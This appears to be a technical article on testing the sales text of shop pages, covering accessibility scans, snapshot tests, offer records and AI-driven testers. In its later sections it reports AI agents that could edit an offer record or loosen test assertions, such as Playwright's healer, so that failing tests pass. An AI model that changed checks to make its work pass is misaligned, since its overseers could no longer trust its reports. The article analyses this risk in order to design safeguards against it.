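An accessibility scan examines a page's markup and styling instead of a screenshot, so it has no pixel tolerance that could hide a changed digit. But most of its rules only check whether text exists where people need it and whether they can read it.

Many teams run scans with axe-core, a free library of rules from the accessibility company Deque. It can run inside a browser test:

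```js
test('the lamp page is accessible', async ({ page }) => {
  await page.goto('/lamp');
  const results = await new AxeBuilder({ page }).analyze();
  expect(results.violations).toEqual([]);
});
```

Playwright opens the page, axe-core applies its rules, and the test fails if any element breaks one. Axe-core lists doubtful cases separately for a person to review, but the test ignores that list.

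The test has no baseline. In the earlier notation, the expected value *e* comes from the rules and not from *f*(*p*₀), so a sentence can change completely without causing a failure, provided the new sentence meets the same rules. (Some tools do store the text that a page exposes to screen readers and compare it later, but that is a text comparison, not a scan.)

### Four rules and the five edits

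Suppose the lamp page also has a photograph, a quantity box and a link to the returns policy. The table shows how four rules from Deque's *List of Axe HTML 4.13 rules* apply to the page.

| Rule | Requirement | What it observes on the lamp page |
|---|---|---|
| `image-alt` | Images have alternative text, or a role that marks them as decoration | Whether the photograph has a description |
| `label` | Every form element has a label | Whether the quantity box has a label |
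| `link-name` | Links have discernible text | Whether the returns link has any text |
| `color-contrast` | Text contrasts enough with its background | The colours of the text, including the offer |

The first three rules don't check the offer, and they accept almost any words in the places they do check. A photograph of the lamp passes `image-alt` with the description "A garden chair". It also passes with an empty description, which identifies the picture as decorative, as Accessibility Insights' *image-alt* explains.

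The contrast rule does examine the offer, but only its colours. It uses the ratio

(*L*₁ + 0.05) / (*L*₂ + 0.05),

where *L*₁ is the luminance of the lighter colour and *L*₂ that of the darker one, on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white. Black on white gives 21:1. The minimum is 4.5:1 for small text and 3:1 for large text, according to web.dev's *Text elements must have sufficient color contrast against the background*. "We will refund" and "we may refund" have the same ratio if the shop prints both in the same black.

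All five edits therefore pass all four rules. The rest of the list wouldn't catch them either, since it covers matters such as heading order, page language and correct markup.

A text edit can still make a scan fail by accident. If "on orders over $75" were a link to the delivery terms, an editor might delete the words but leave an empty link, which would fail the `link-name` rule. A programmer could fix this by deleting the link, and the page would still offer free delivery to everyone.

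The delivery edit could even turn a failed accessibility scan into a pass. If the shop printed "on orders over $75" in pale grey (#AAAAAA) on white, the contrast would be only 2.3:1 and the scan would fail. Deleting the phrase would remove both the failure and the condition. A team fixing accessibility problems might count this as progress, when it should have made the text darker. The contrast rule can still stop a redesign from fading a qualifier until customers struggle to read it.

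Accessibility tests that measure visible text don't help if a stylesheet hides the qualifier completely. Axe-core has an experimental rule that reports hidden content, but Deque leaves it off by default.

### What the guidelines ask for

Most of these rules come from the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), published by the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C). The guidelines cover whether people, including disabled people, can perceive a page, operate its controls and understand its content. Individual requirements, called *success criteria*, are set at three levels: A, AA and AAA. The usual target is level AA, which includes the level A criteria.

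None of the criteria requires a commercial claim to be true. A false former price, such as "Was $99" in clear black text, can satisfy all of them. This is reasonable because the guidelines address barriers that keep disabled people from using a page, and a false price misleads customers whether or not they have a disability.

Some accessibility criteria concern meaning, such as the one that requires headings and labels to describe their topic or purpose. A strict human auditor might object to the heading "Money-back guarantee" above a sentence that reads "we may refund", but could just as well accept it because the heading still describes the topic.

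The closest provision is criterion 3.3.4, at level AA, which covers pages where users make legal commitments or financial transactions. W3C's *Error Prevention (Legal, Financial, Data)* (2008) requires at least one of three safeguards:

- **Reversible.** The user can reverse the submission. W3C's *[DRAFT] Error prevention* gives the example of a shop that lets customers cancel a purchase within 24 hours.
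- **Checked.** The site checks the user's data for input errors and gives the user a chance to correct them.
- **Confirmed.** The user can review, confirm and correct the information before finalizing the submission.

The criterion is meant to protect people from the consequences of their own mistakes, such as ordering ten lamps instead of one. It doesn't cover the shop's mistakes. If the lamp checkout has a review page showing $49 for the lamp and $6 for delivery, with a button to change the order, it meets the third option before and after the delivery edit.

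The review page gives a careful customer a chance to notice the $6, but the earlier offer of free delivery is still false. Criterion 3.3.6 applies the same three options to any page that requires users to submit information, according to W3C's *Understanding SC 3.3.6 Error Prevention (All) (Level AAA)*. It doesn't require an offer to be true either.

An axe-core scan wouldn't even check the review page against 3.3.4, because none of the rules in version 4.13 is for that criterion.

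### How much of the guidelines a scan covers

Automated tools cannot test everything in WCAG, partly because the guidelines are "targeted at humans, not code" (Roselli, 2023, *Comparing Manual and Free Automated WCAG Reviews*). Estimates of how much automated tools can test vary widely because people measure coverage in different ways.

The best-known high figure comes from Deque itself. Its 2021 report, *The Automated Accessibility Coverage Report*, combined the results of more than 2,000 audits, covering over 13,000 pages or page states. Deque's auditors had used both axe-core and manual tests. They recorded 294,958 issues, of which the automated tests found 57.38%.

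The automated tests found issues under only 16 of the 50 success criteria, or 32%. The two percentages can differ so much because a few kinds of issue are very common. Poor contrast alone accounted for 30% of all issues and 44% of those found automatically. The tests did much worse on criteria that depend on what text means. People, rather than the tests, found all 1,228 issues with headings and labels, all 1,376 with the purpose of links, and all 15 under criterion 3.3.4.

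Deque prefers to count issues because each one needs a repair. Ten unlabeled form fields break one criterion but take far more work to fix than one. This makes sense for planning repairs, but Deque sells testing tools and says it wanted to disprove the common estimate of 20–30%. It did lower its result by leaving out doubtful cases and counting faults in a shared header only once.

The figure is also somewhat dated. About 18% of the issues found automatically fell under a criterion for markup errors that W3C has since declared obsolete. Without that criterion, the share of issues found automatically falls from 57% to 53%.

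The UK Government Digital Service (GDS) built a page full of deliberate faults to test accessibility checkers. *What we found when we tested tools on the world's least-accessible webpage* (2017) reports the results for ten tools and 143 faults. The best tool found 37% of the faults, or 41% if prompts for a manual check are counted. All ten together found 71%. *How do automated accessibility checkers compare?* gives updated results from April 2018 for 13 tools and 142 faults. Individual tools found between 13% and 40% of the faults, and axe found 29%.

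Axe probably scored so much lower here because GDS chose faults for variety. Deque counted every occurrence of a contrast problem in its audits, which favoured a tool that detects them well.

Wilco Fiers, who was helping to run a W3C group on accessibility testing, criticised the GDS method in a comment on the 2017 post. He pointed out that no real site looks like this page and that tools designed to avoid false alarms will miss more faults. Anika Henke replied for the project that isolated faults make tools easier to compare. Another commenter, Steve Green, thought the page was too easy because it had no complex components such as date pickers, which tools handle badly.

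The 57% and 29% figures are shares of accessibility problems, so they don't measure how likely a scan is to catch a changed promise. A tool that found every problem in both samples would still miss the five edits. GDS came closest to testing writing quality by including text that wasn't in plain language, which it expected tools to miss.

### When two customers get different promises

The sale claim on the lamp page might be a link to the rest of the sale:

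```html
<a href="/sale" aria-label="Save 40%">Save up to 40%</a>
```

The `aria-label` gives the link its *accessible name*, the text that a screen reader announces for it. A customer who looks at the page reads "Save up to 40%", while one who uses a screen reader hears "Save 40%", which is a stronger promise. This could easily happen if an editor maintains the visible text in the content management system and a programmer typed the label into the template.

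The `link-name` rule passes because the link has text. But axe-core also has a rule called `label-content-name-mismatch`, which compares the visible text with the accessible name. W3C's *Proposed Visible label is part of accessible name* sets out the comparison in detail:

1. Remove any text in round brackets and ignore differences in capitalization.
2. Replace everything except letters and digits with spaces, then split the text into words.
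3. Pass the element if all the visible words appear in the accessible name, in the same order and with no other words between them.

The visible words here are "save", "up", "to" and "40", but the accessible name has only "save" and "40", so the link correctly fails.

The rule can also detect when someone edits only the visible text or only the accessible name. In the table, each part of the offer is a link, and an editor has changed its visible text but not its accessible name.

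| Edit | Visible text | Accessible name | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund | we may refund | we will refund | Fails |
| Discount | save 40% | save up to 40% | Fails |
| Former-price | Was $99 | Was $79 | Fails |
| Delivery | Free delivery | Free delivery on orders over $75 | Passes |
| Wording-only | Satisfaction guarantee | Money-back guarantee | Fails |

The delivery edit passes because the accessible name is allowed to contain extra words before or after the visible ones. Deque's *Elements must have their visible text as part of their accessible name* explains that the rule is for people who control a page by speaking. They can say "Free delivery" to select the link even if its name also mentions $75. But sighted customers still see an unconditional offer, while screen reader users get a conditional one.

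Under W3C's version of the rule, two other mismatches would pass:

- The visible text is "Free delivery (on orders over $75)" and the accessible name is "Free delivery". The comparison ignores the condition because it is in brackets.
- The visible text is "Save 40%" and the accessible name is "Save $40". Without the symbols, both become "save 40", although 40% of $79 is only $31.60.

Axe-core's own rule may treat brackets and symbols differently. Many teams won't see its results anyway, because Deque classes the rule as experimental and turns it off by default in axe-core. Deque's list says that the axe browser extensions run it, but a reply to a bug report on GitHub explains that the DevTools extension didn't do so by default either, at least in the version that the report concerned. A programmer can switch the rule on for the lamp test by adding one line before `.analyze()`:

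```js
.options({ rules: { 'label-content-name-mismatch': { enabled: true } } })
```

Even then, the rule covers only interactive elements, such as links, buttons, tabs and menu items, that have both visible text and a separate label. It doesn't apply to the sale claim on the original lamp page because the claim is an ordinary paragraph.

A programmer shouldn't put an `aria-label` on plain text. Deque's *alt text missing* advises that generic elements such as `span` and `div` need a role before they can have this attribute. Axe-core has a separate rule against attributes that an element's role doesn't allow, which might report the label. But that rule checks only whether the attribute is allowed, so it would treat "Save up to 40%" and "Save 40%" alike.

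Plain text can also differ between customers without an `aria-label`:

```html
<p>
  <span aria-hidden="true">Save up to 40%</span>
  <span class="visually-hidden">Save 40%</span>
</p>
```

Screen readers skip the first phrase, which appears on the screen, and announce the second, which the stylesheet hides from view. Programmers have good uses for visually hidden text, such as adding "former price" for people who can't see that a price has a line through it. The comparison rule doesn't apply to the paragraph, so it would miss the difference between the discounts.

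A sale banner is another likely place for a mismatch, because the claim may be part of an image. If the image shows "Save up to 40%" and its alternative text is "Save 40%", the `image-alt` rule passes because the alternative text exists. Making the banner a link wouldn't help, since W3C's comparison excludes text inside images. Someone would have to compare the image with its alternative text to find the missing "up to".

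## Tests that compare the words or the offer

A shop could close most of these gaps by testing the words themselves. A test that requires the page to match the four lines of the lamp's offer exactly fails after each of the five edits.

### Matching the exact text

The simplest method is a full-sentence assertion, like the one that a programmer typed into the purchase test for the delivery line.

A *text snapshot* saves the typing. The test reads the offer and compares it with a stored copy:

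```js
const offer = page.locator('[data-cy="offer"]');
expect(await offer.innerText()).toMatchSnapshot('offer.txt');
```

Playwright saves the text to `offer.txt` on the first run, and the test fails if the text differs at all on a later run. Nobody has to read that text before it becomes the baseline, whereas a programmer who types the expected sentence into a test has to read it at least once.

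Playwright can also compare part of the *accessibility tree*, the version of the page that the browser prepares for screen readers and similar software:

```js
await expect(offer).toMatchAriaSnapshot(`
  - paragraph: Was $79, now $49.
  - paragraph: "Sale: save up to 40%."
  - paragraph: Free delivery on orders over $75.
  - paragraph: "Money-back guarantee: return it within 30 days and we will refund the full price."
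`);
```

This test checks each element's role as well as its words, so it would also fail if a paragraph became a heading. Both snapshots omit text that a stylesheet hides with `display: none`, so they would detect that a qualifier had been hidden, which a comparison of the markup's text would miss.

If the sale claim has one phrase for the screen and another for screen readers, as in the `aria-hidden` example, the accessibility tree contains only the second, so an editor could change the visible phrase without making the test fail. The test can also miss a change if programmers put patterns in the expected tree. For example, `/Was \$\d+, now \$\d+\./` would accept any two whole-dollar prices, including a false former price.

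### Which sentences are worth it

An exact-text test detects a change of words, but not whether the promise has changed. It fails in the same way for the wording-only edit and the refund edit, so somebody has to read both changes to see which one alters the promise.

The more text the tests cover, the more alarms the team has to read. Suppose the shop's editors make 100 text changes a month, two of which change a promise by mistake. If every sentence on the site has an exact-text test, the team gets 100 alarms, 98 of them unnecessary. Suppose instead that the tests cover only the delivery terms and the guarantee, and that ten of the changes, including both mistakes, affect those lines. The team then gets ten alarms, and the two mistakes are much easier to spot.

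The shop can't safely reduce the number by ignoring small edits. *perturber* (2026) describes a service that rewrites text while trying to preserve its meaning. An automated judge decided whether each rewrite had kept the meaning, and its verdicts were almost unrelated to how much of the text had changed. The same was true of the lamp edits.

A description of the change may be more useful than its size. *Testora* (2025) presents a tool that generates tests for a code change, finds differences in the program's behaviour, and uses the programmer's written description to judge whether each difference was intended. The tool found 19 real problems at an average cost of $0.003 per change. If an editor had described the delivery edit as "shorten delivery line", a similar tool might have flagged that the new line also removes a condition. But editors don't always describe their changes in a content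 management system.

An exact-match test seems well worth the effort for the guarantee. The sentence rarely changes, the same wording can cover every product, and a mistake could affect anyone who returns something. The price line is less suitable because it changes with every sale.

### Comparing the page with an offer record

Instead of storing last week's words, the shop can store what it has agreed to offer. An *offer record* is an approved statement of prices, conditions and guarantees, kept apart from the page and used as an oracle. For the lamp it could be very short:

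```json
{
  "price": 49,
  "formerPrice": 79,
  "freeDeliveryOver": 75,
  "refund": { "required": true, "withinDays": 30 }
}
```

In the terms of Barr and colleagues, this is a specified oracle. A test can read the numbers from the page and compare them with the record:

```js
const text = await offer.innerText();
const read = (pattern) => Number(text.match(pattern)?.[1]);

expect(read(/was \$(\d+)/i)).toBe(record.formerPrice);
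expect(read(/now \$(\d+)/i)).toBe(record.price);
expect(read(/free delivery on orders over \$(\d+)/i)).toBe(record.freeDeliveryOver);
expect(read(/within (\d+) days/i)).toBe(record.refund.withinDays);
```

After the former-price edit, the first check finds 99 where the record has 79, so the test fails. After the delivery edit, the third pattern doesn't match, so `read` returns "not a number", which doesn't equal 75, and the test also fails. The last line would catch a change from 30 days to 3.

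The wording-only edit passes, as it should, because the rules don't cover the heading. The shop can also change its prices without rewriting the test. Someone approves a new record, and the test then checks that the page matches it.

A test that extracts the numbers can still miss a change in the offer, or fail when the offer is the same. The pattern for the current price reads "$49.50" as 49, so the test would miss a change in the cents. If an editor writes "Free delivery when you spend over $75", the delivery pattern finds nothing and the test fails, although the terms are the same. Like `cy.contains`, the delivery pattern also still matches if somebody adds a qualifier after "$75".

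Shops also label former prices in many ways. *Web Price Extraction* (2026), which is about collecting current prices from many sites, lists the clues its software uses to rule out other numbers. A crossed-out price, or one near the word "was", is probably a former price. "Regular", "MSRP" and "list price" also suggest that a number isn't what the customer pays, and "save" usually introduces the size of a discount. A shop testing its own pages can avoid most of this guesswork by giving each number a hidden identifier, such as `data-cy="former-price"`.

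The record can also contain facts that aren't on the page, such as the date a sale ends. An exact-text test can't detect that a former price has become misleading with age, but a daily test that checks the record can fail once the end date has passed.

### Rules that need no record

Some mistakes make a page contradict itself, and a test can find these without an offer record. After the former-price edit, for example, the lamp's 51% reduction contradicts "up to 40%". This rule compares the two:

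```js
const saving = Math.round(100 * (1 - read(/now \$(\d+)/i) / read(/was \$(\d+)/i)));
const [, upTo, claim] = text.match(/save (up to )?(\d+)%/i);

if (upTo) expect(saving).toBeLessThanOrEqual(Number(claim));
else expect(saving).toBeGreaterThanOrEqual(Number(claim));
```

The test passes on the original page, where the lamp's saving is 38% and the claim is "up to 40%". The rule also catches the discount edit, because without "up to" it requires a saving of at least 40%.

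A contradiction doesn't show which statement is wrong. When the test finds a 51% saving beside a claim of "up to 40%", the cause could be a mistyped former price or an outdated sale claim. The rule also misses smaller errors. A false former price of $82 passes because the saving rounds to 40%. "Was $99" would also pass if the editor had changed the claim to "up to 55%" as well.

Other rules compare the page with the rest of the shop. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026), a paper on artificial websites for training AI agents, distinguishes invalid prices from conflicting ones. A conflict occurs when the same fact has incompatible values on different pages or in the database. For the lamp shop, a rule could require that if the delivery line has no minimum order, the checkout adds nothing for delivery. After the delivery edit, the checkout still adds $6, so the test fails.

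The table shows the result for each edit. It comes from reading the rules above, not from running them on a live shop.

| Edit | Exact text | Offer record | Discount rule | Delivery rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund | Fails | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Discount | Fails | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Former-price | Fails | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Delivery | Fails | Fails | Passes | Fails |
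| Wording-only | Fails | Passes | Passes | Passes |

Together, the record and the two rules catch three of the four edits that change the promise, missing only the refund edit. They don't flag the wording-only edit.

### "Will" and "may"

The offer record lists a refund as required, but no rule compares this with the page. A programmer could add a test that searches the page for "we will refund the full price", which would catch the refund edit. But the test would also reject "you get all your money back", which means the same thing, and accept "we will refund the full price if our manager agrees", which lets the shop refuse. A better test would have to decide whether the sentence commits the shop to paying.

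Lawyers face a similar problem when they compare a contract with a standard template. *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (2025) describes a method in which a language model splits the template into key concepts and checks whether the contract *entails* each one, meaning that the concept must hold if the contract does. The model can also reverse the comparison to find anything added to the template.

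Checking both directions would work well on the lamp page. Saying that the shop will refund the price implies that it may, but the reverse isn't true, so the refund edit weakens the promise. The table gives the answers a careful reader should reach for all five edits, if "up to" means only a maximum.

| Edit | Does the old text entail the new? | Does the new text entail the old? | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
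| Refund | Yes | No | The shop promises less |
| Discount | No | Yes | The shop promises more |
| Former-price | No | No | The shop makes a different claim |
| Delivery | No | Yes | The shop promises more |
| Wording-only | Yes | Yes | The promise stays the same |

A model that gave these answers reliably would distinguish the wording-only edit from the other four. The reviewer could also see from the answers whether customers had lost something or gained a claim that the shop might not want to honour.

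The evidence on how reliably models compare legal text is mixed. *Better Call CLAUSE* (Roy Choudhury, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2025) used language models to plant flaws in thousands of real contracts, for example by leaving out a necessary term or making one clause contradict another. It then tested whether four models could detect the flaws. On one of the two collections of contracts, Gemini 2.5 Flash detected more than 90% of the flaws (its *recall*), but only about 49% of its alarms were correct (its *precision*). If half the contracts were flawed, a model that raised the alarm every time would do about as well.

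Those models are now old, and four lines about a lamp should be easier to judge than a long contract. The judge in *perturber* did better at telling harmless rewrites from harmful ones. It classified the meaning as preserved in 67% of the rewrites that were supposed to preserve it, and in 15% of those that changed the content. A shop might find a 15% miss rate too high for a guarantee, though. Checking the guarantee for an exact match would catch every change to its words, but would also raise a few unnecessary alarms.

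### When the record is wrong

If someone mistakenly enters the lamp's former price in the record as 99, the correct page fails the test, and an editor may change "$79" to "$99" to make it pass.

Some shops would fill in the page directly from the record, so the page and the expected value would both be 99 and the test would pass. A test that takes its expected sentence from the page's own translation file has the same weakness. To catch the mistake, the shop needs a separate source, such as its past sales, which would show that the lamp never cost $99.

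Prices of similar products can provide another check. *A Modular LLM Framework for Explainable Price Outlier Detection* (2026) describes software that uses language models to find comparable products and flag prices that look too high. Its results matched human experts' judgments 76.3% of the time. It might well flag a $49 lamp mispriced at $490, but it would probably miss one mispriced at $99, because that is an ordinary price for a lamp.

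The record is also a poor safeguard if the person or program that edits the page can edit the record too. An AI agent that has to launch a sale and get every test to pass could change both. *ProductWebBench* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for AI agents that modify existing websites, fixes all its checks before the agent starts, so the agent can't make a failed test pass by changing what the test expects.

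Their results suggest this independence is useful. In 674 runs on existing sites, the agents passed every check on their assigned work. In 190 of those runs (28.2%), the site failed at least one check on something else, such as its text, layout or error messages. The 28.2% covers many kinds of damage, so it isn't an estimate of how often agents change a promise.

### AI testers that work from written requirements

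An offer record has to be in a form that a program can compare. Many companies have their terms only in ordinary prose, and some AI testers can turn prose into checks. The system in *WebTestPilot* does it like this:

1. A language model splits a written requirement into steps, each with a condition, an action and an expected result.
2. The model looks at the pages visited so far and infers expectations that the requirement doesn't spell out. If a product should be "in the cart", for example, the products that were there before should still be there.
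3. It defines the data it needs from the page and writes the check as program code.
4. The system extracts those values from the page and runs the checks before and after the action.

Code makes the final comparison because models can be inconsistent even about simple questions. The researchers showed five models a picture of a shopping cart and asked each ten times whether it contained only one item. They got seven different answers.

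The researchers tested WebTestPilot on four open-source web applications, one of them a shop. They wrote 100 requirements, mostly from the applications' user guides, and planted one bug for each requirement. WebTestPilot detected the bugs with 96% precision and 96% recall, compared with 26% precision and 69% recall for PinATA, an earlier AI tester. It also found 22 of 23 real bugs that they had reproduced from public reports.

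These are excellent results, but the planted bugs were missing buttons, actions that did nothing, broken navigation and incorrect data. Incorrect data is the closest to a false price. None of the groups covers a guarantee that has become weaker while the rest of the page still works.

The researchers acknowledge that the system also depends on complete requirements. If a shop's requirement includes "the lamp page offers free delivery on orders over $75", WebTestPilot could presumably write a check that fails after the delivery edit. If the requirement only describes how to buy a lamp, WebTestPilot has no basis for checking the $75 condition. In one experiment using GPT-4.1, randomly removing a tenth of the sentences cut the share of tests the system completed from 100% to 70%. Shortening or restyling the requirements had the same effect, so missing information was not the only problem.

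### AI testers that write their own checklists

A shop might want to give an AI agent its website and a short description and let the agent decide what to check. *WebTestBench* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, March 2026) tested this approach with ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 100 web applications. An AI website builder had generated the applications and introduced their defects in the process. Each model received the instruction that had produced the site, wrote a checklist of up to 20 items, and worked through the list in a browser.

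Human annotators had already written their own checklists, with 1,750 items in total, and marked each item as a pass or a fail. Kong and colleagues used these checklists to calculate two scores. *Coverage* is the share of the annotators' items that the model's checklist also included.

*F1* combines precision (*P*) and recall (*R*) in one number:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

For example, an exact-text test of the lamp page raises an alarm for each of the five edits. Four of the alarms are correct, so the test's precision is 80%. It misses none of the changed promises, so its recall is 100%. Its F1 score is 89%. Raising an alarm about everything gives a high F1 score only when most things really are wrong.

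The models did badly overall, with F1 scores between 15.2% and 26.4%, and they had particular trouble with content:

| | Coverage | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | 76–83% | 11.9–30.9% |
| Content | 36–61% | 1.7–15.3% |

Incomplete checklists were one cause. Even when a model's checklist included some of the content items, it often left out the ones with defects. Models also tended to pass an item when they found no clear evidence against it, and they sometimes reported a defect when a page was just slow to update.

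Kong and colleagues separated the two stages by giving four of the models the human checklist and asking them only to find the defects. The table shows their F1 scores.

| Model | Content, own checklist | Content, human checklist | Functionality, own checklist | Functionality, human checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2-Flash | 7.3% | 15.8% | 21.9% | 19.3% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 2.6% | 31.2% | 20.1% | 26.4% |
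| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.7% | 30.7% | 22.2% | 34.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 15.3% | 38.2% | 30.9% | 42.0% |

Content scores at least doubled for every model when the models were told what to check. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 1.7% to 30.7%, which is encouraging for a shop willing to write down its terms, although still poor. By Kong and colleagues' own figures, Step-3.5-Flash did worse on functionality than on content, although they write that content remained the weakest area for all four models.

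The content results are based on few cases, since only 48 of the 251 content items were real defects. The published scores appear to be averages across applications, so a single missed defect could reduce an application's score to zero.

"Content" here means whether the displayed information is accurate, complete and consistent with the instruction. One example requires every picture on an iPhone page to be related to the iPhone. The instructions averaged only 128 tokens, or roughly a hundred words, which leaves little room for commercial terms. A tester given the instruction "build a page that sells a lamp with a guarantee" would have no grounds to object to "we may refund the full price", because the sentence fits the theme.

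### Newer results and altered prices

Two months later, *From Runnable to Shippable* (2026) reported much better coverage. Its system generated tests for 101 web applications and covered 88.9% of the reference cases, including 87.6% of those about displayed data. The problem with content may remain, however. The system wrote an average of 23.5 tests per application to match 6.4 reference cases, whereas the models in WebTestBench could write at most 20 items to match an average of 17.5. The few requirements the system missed couldn't be derived from the general description of the site, and a shop's delivery threshold could easily be one of those.

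Newer models still miss many defects without a checklist. In *Framework and Benchmark for Code-Driven Agentic Testing in Web Development* (Hong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), models explored 102 AI-generated applications by writing their own browser scripts. Claude Opus 4.7 found the most known bugs, about 43%. GPT-5.5 found about 39%, up from 18% for GPT-5.4, so models released since the study may do considerably better.

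The benchmark covers only functional correctness, such as interactions, layout and performance. The annotators shortened text, such as product descriptions, when an application had too much for the available AI tools to generate. Shortening the text was reasonable for testing buttons and menus, but the results don't measure how well these models would check sales text.

Giving an AI tester a list of terms to check doesn't make its alarms reliable either. *WebCraftBench* (2026) points out that a failed check may be the agent's own mistake. A shop that supplies the terms from its offer record would still have to confirm some of the alarms by hand.

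The closest published test of altered prices used AI shopping agents rather than testing agents. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Safety under E-commerce Deceptive Interfaces*, Shi, Fang and Chen (2026) gave agents 45 shopping tasks and interfered with the pages while the agents worked. In one condition, they raised the checkout total to 120% of the correct amount, which would turn the lamp's $55 into $66. Some agents were explicitly told to check that the total equalled the items plus delivery and taxes, minus discounts, and to stop if it didn't. Even with those instructions, GPT-5.1 consistently failed to detect the change and went on to the checkout.

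GPT-5.1 is an older model, and an agent buying a lamp may check the total less carefully than one whose only job is to find mistakes. Even so, a shop has little reason to rely on a language model for this check, because the purchase test with its hard-coded "$55" would have failed every time the total was $66. There seems to be no comparable published test of whether shopping or testing agents notice weakened guarantees.

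## Who approves changed text when software or AI edits it

A test that compares the words on a page with an oracle can report that "we will refund" has become "we may refund". Someone still has to decide whether the shop wants to make the weaker promise. That person must know what the shop has agreed to offer and have the authority to change it. A programmer who can approve a new typeface may not have the authority to change the returns policy.

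Many testing tools offer no separate step for authorising a change. When a comparison fails, the programmer can correct the page or replace the baseline, which usually takes one command or click. Replacing the baseline sets *e* = *f*(*p*₁) in the earlier notation. The difference between the page and its baseline is then zero, so the test passes whatever promises *p*₁ contains.

### One command for every difference

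Suppose the shop has 40 product pages, and its tests store a screenshot and a copy of the offer's text for each. A designer changes the typeface, so all 40 screenshots differ from their baselines. In the same week, an editor makes the refund edit on the lamp page, and one text comparison fails as well. The programmer looks at a few screenshots, recognises the new typeface and runs this command:

```
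npx playwright test --update-snapshots
```

Playwright replaces all 41 files. The programmer meant to approve the redesign, but has also approved the refund edit without reading it. In a screenshot service, clicking a button that accepts every difference has the same effect.

The project's version history shows who replaced the files and which line of the stored text changed. A colleague might notice that line if she reads that far. But the history doesn't show whether anyone responsible for returns agreed to the new wording.

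A more careful programmer could update only the screenshots, if the team keeps those tests in their own folder:

```
npx playwright test screenshots --update-snapshots
```

A new typeface shouldn't change any words, so a text comparison that still fails stands out. A new style that displays text in capitals is an exception, because it changes what `innerText` returns. The team could also require a named person to approve any change to the stored text, which GitHub supports. Neither precaution helps with edits that reach customers without going through the tests.

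### Snapshot tests in practice

Developers often replace baselines. Fujita, Tomizawa and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Snapshot Testing*, cite their earlier finding that 8.2% of commits (saved sets of code changes) in projects with snapshot tests updated the stored files. The figure counts every update, so it doesn't show how many were mistakes.

They also surveyed 60 developers with experience of snapshot testing. When asked about difficulties, 17 (28.3%) mentioned reviewing or interpreting large results, and 13 (21.7%) mentioned false alarms. But 16 listed easy checking of results as a benefit, and 10 listed easy updating. The two groups may have been thinking of snapshots of different sizes.

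In one example from the study, a test drags a slider and checks its position, but the stored snapshot runs to 252 lines of styling and markup. Another version of the test stores only the slider's position, "0px". A changed word would be much easier to spot in the four lines of the lamp's offer than in a copy of the whole page.

Snapshot tests are still useful. In the projects where Fujita and colleagues could run mutation testing, adding snapshot tests to the other tests detected 1.3 times as many faults. But a developer can also replace a baseline accidentally. If someone deletes the stored file, Jest saves the current result as the new baseline on the next run, without comparing it to anything.

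### Software that repairs failing tests

Some tools now change the test for the programmer. Playwright includes a *healer*, an AI agent that repairs failing tests. According to Playwright, it works like this:

1. It repeats the steps that failed.
2. It inspects the current page for equivalent elements or ways to complete the task.
3. It suggests a patch, such as a new locator, a longer wait or corrected data.
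4. It reruns the test until the test passes or built-in limits stop the process.

The healer produces a passing test, or a skipped one if it concludes that the website is broken. The documentation's example patches don't include a change to the expected text, but the page doesn't rule one out.

A demonstration on a personal blog suggests that Playwright's healer agent can change a test's assertions so that the test passes. In debbie.codes' *Fixing Failing Tests Automatically with Playwright's New Healer Agent*, the healer starts with nine failing tests and updates locators and assertions to match the current site. One test checked for a heading that matched a certain pattern, but the page had two separate headings. The healer loosened the pattern, and the test passed.

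That may have been the right repair. On the lamp page, a similar one could hide a false promise. Suppose a test expects "Free delivery on orders over $75." and fails after the delivery edit. The healer opens the page and finds "Free delivery." Everything on the page works, so it has little reason to conclude that the site is broken. It could repair the test in two ways:

| New expectation | Result on the edited page | What the test would accept later |
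|---|---|---|
| `'Free delivery.'`, matched exactly | Passes | Only the new sentence |
| `/free delivery/i` | Passes | Any line that contains "free delivery" |

The looser pattern is worse in the long run, because the test would miss the next change to the terms too.

The healer sometimes skips a failing test instead of making it pass. In the blog's demonstration, one test failed because the server wasn't responding, so the healer marked it to be skipped and left a comment explaining the problem. At the end, 104 tests passed and three were skipped, with an explanation for every change. A programmer who read the explanation for the delivery test could reject the repair, but the blog also invites readers to start the healer and walk away, and someone in a hurry may read only the number of passing tests.

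Playwright's planner agent explores a site and writes a test plan, and its generator agent turns the plan into tests. If the planner first visits the lamp page after the delivery edit, it may record "Free delivery" as the expected result. The team can give the planner a product requirements document, but this is optional.

A shop can reduce these risks by letting the healer change locators but not expected sales text or the offer record.

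### AI tools that rewrite sales copy

Other AI tools change the page itself by writing new headlines and product descriptions meant to increase sales. The accounts below come from the tools' makers, who have an interest in making the tools sound effective and safe.

Optimizely's Page Copy Optimization agent reads a page and suggests rewrites in a report. Its listed tools let it browse the web and create the report, but not publish, so someone has to move the new text to the site. A company can also make the agent one step in a longer automated workflow, in which case the other steps determine whether a person approves the text.

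In an optional field, the user can list two or three claims that the agent must keep when it rewrites the text. The delivery condition and the guarantee would be good choices.

In *How AI Is Changing Conversion Rate Optimization*, Keak's chief executive, Fabrice (2026), describes an Auto Pilot mode that writes variants, tests them on visitors, keeps the winners and starts again without human intervention. Customers can instead choose a supervised mode and approve each test before it goes live. They can also limit what the software may change.

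In response to the worry that AI might harm a brand, Fabrice explains that a variant wins only if it performs statistically better than the original. This rule protects the shop from text that sells badly, but text that sells well because it promises too much can still win.

SeaText changes the live page through a script. According to SeaText's *How AI Improves Website Conversion Rates*, its software can rewrite headlines and offers to match the search or advertisement that brought a visitor there. It also tests small wording changes and applies the winners automatically. Customers can set approval rules, limit how many visitors see a variant, and restore the original text.

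| Tool | What happens to new text | Human approval |
|---|---|---|
| Optimizely | Goes into a report | Someone has to publish it, unless a larger workflow does |
| Keak | Appears on the live site in tests, and Auto Pilot keeps the winners | Available in supervised mode |
| SeaText | Appears on the live page through a script, and winners stay | Available through approval rules |

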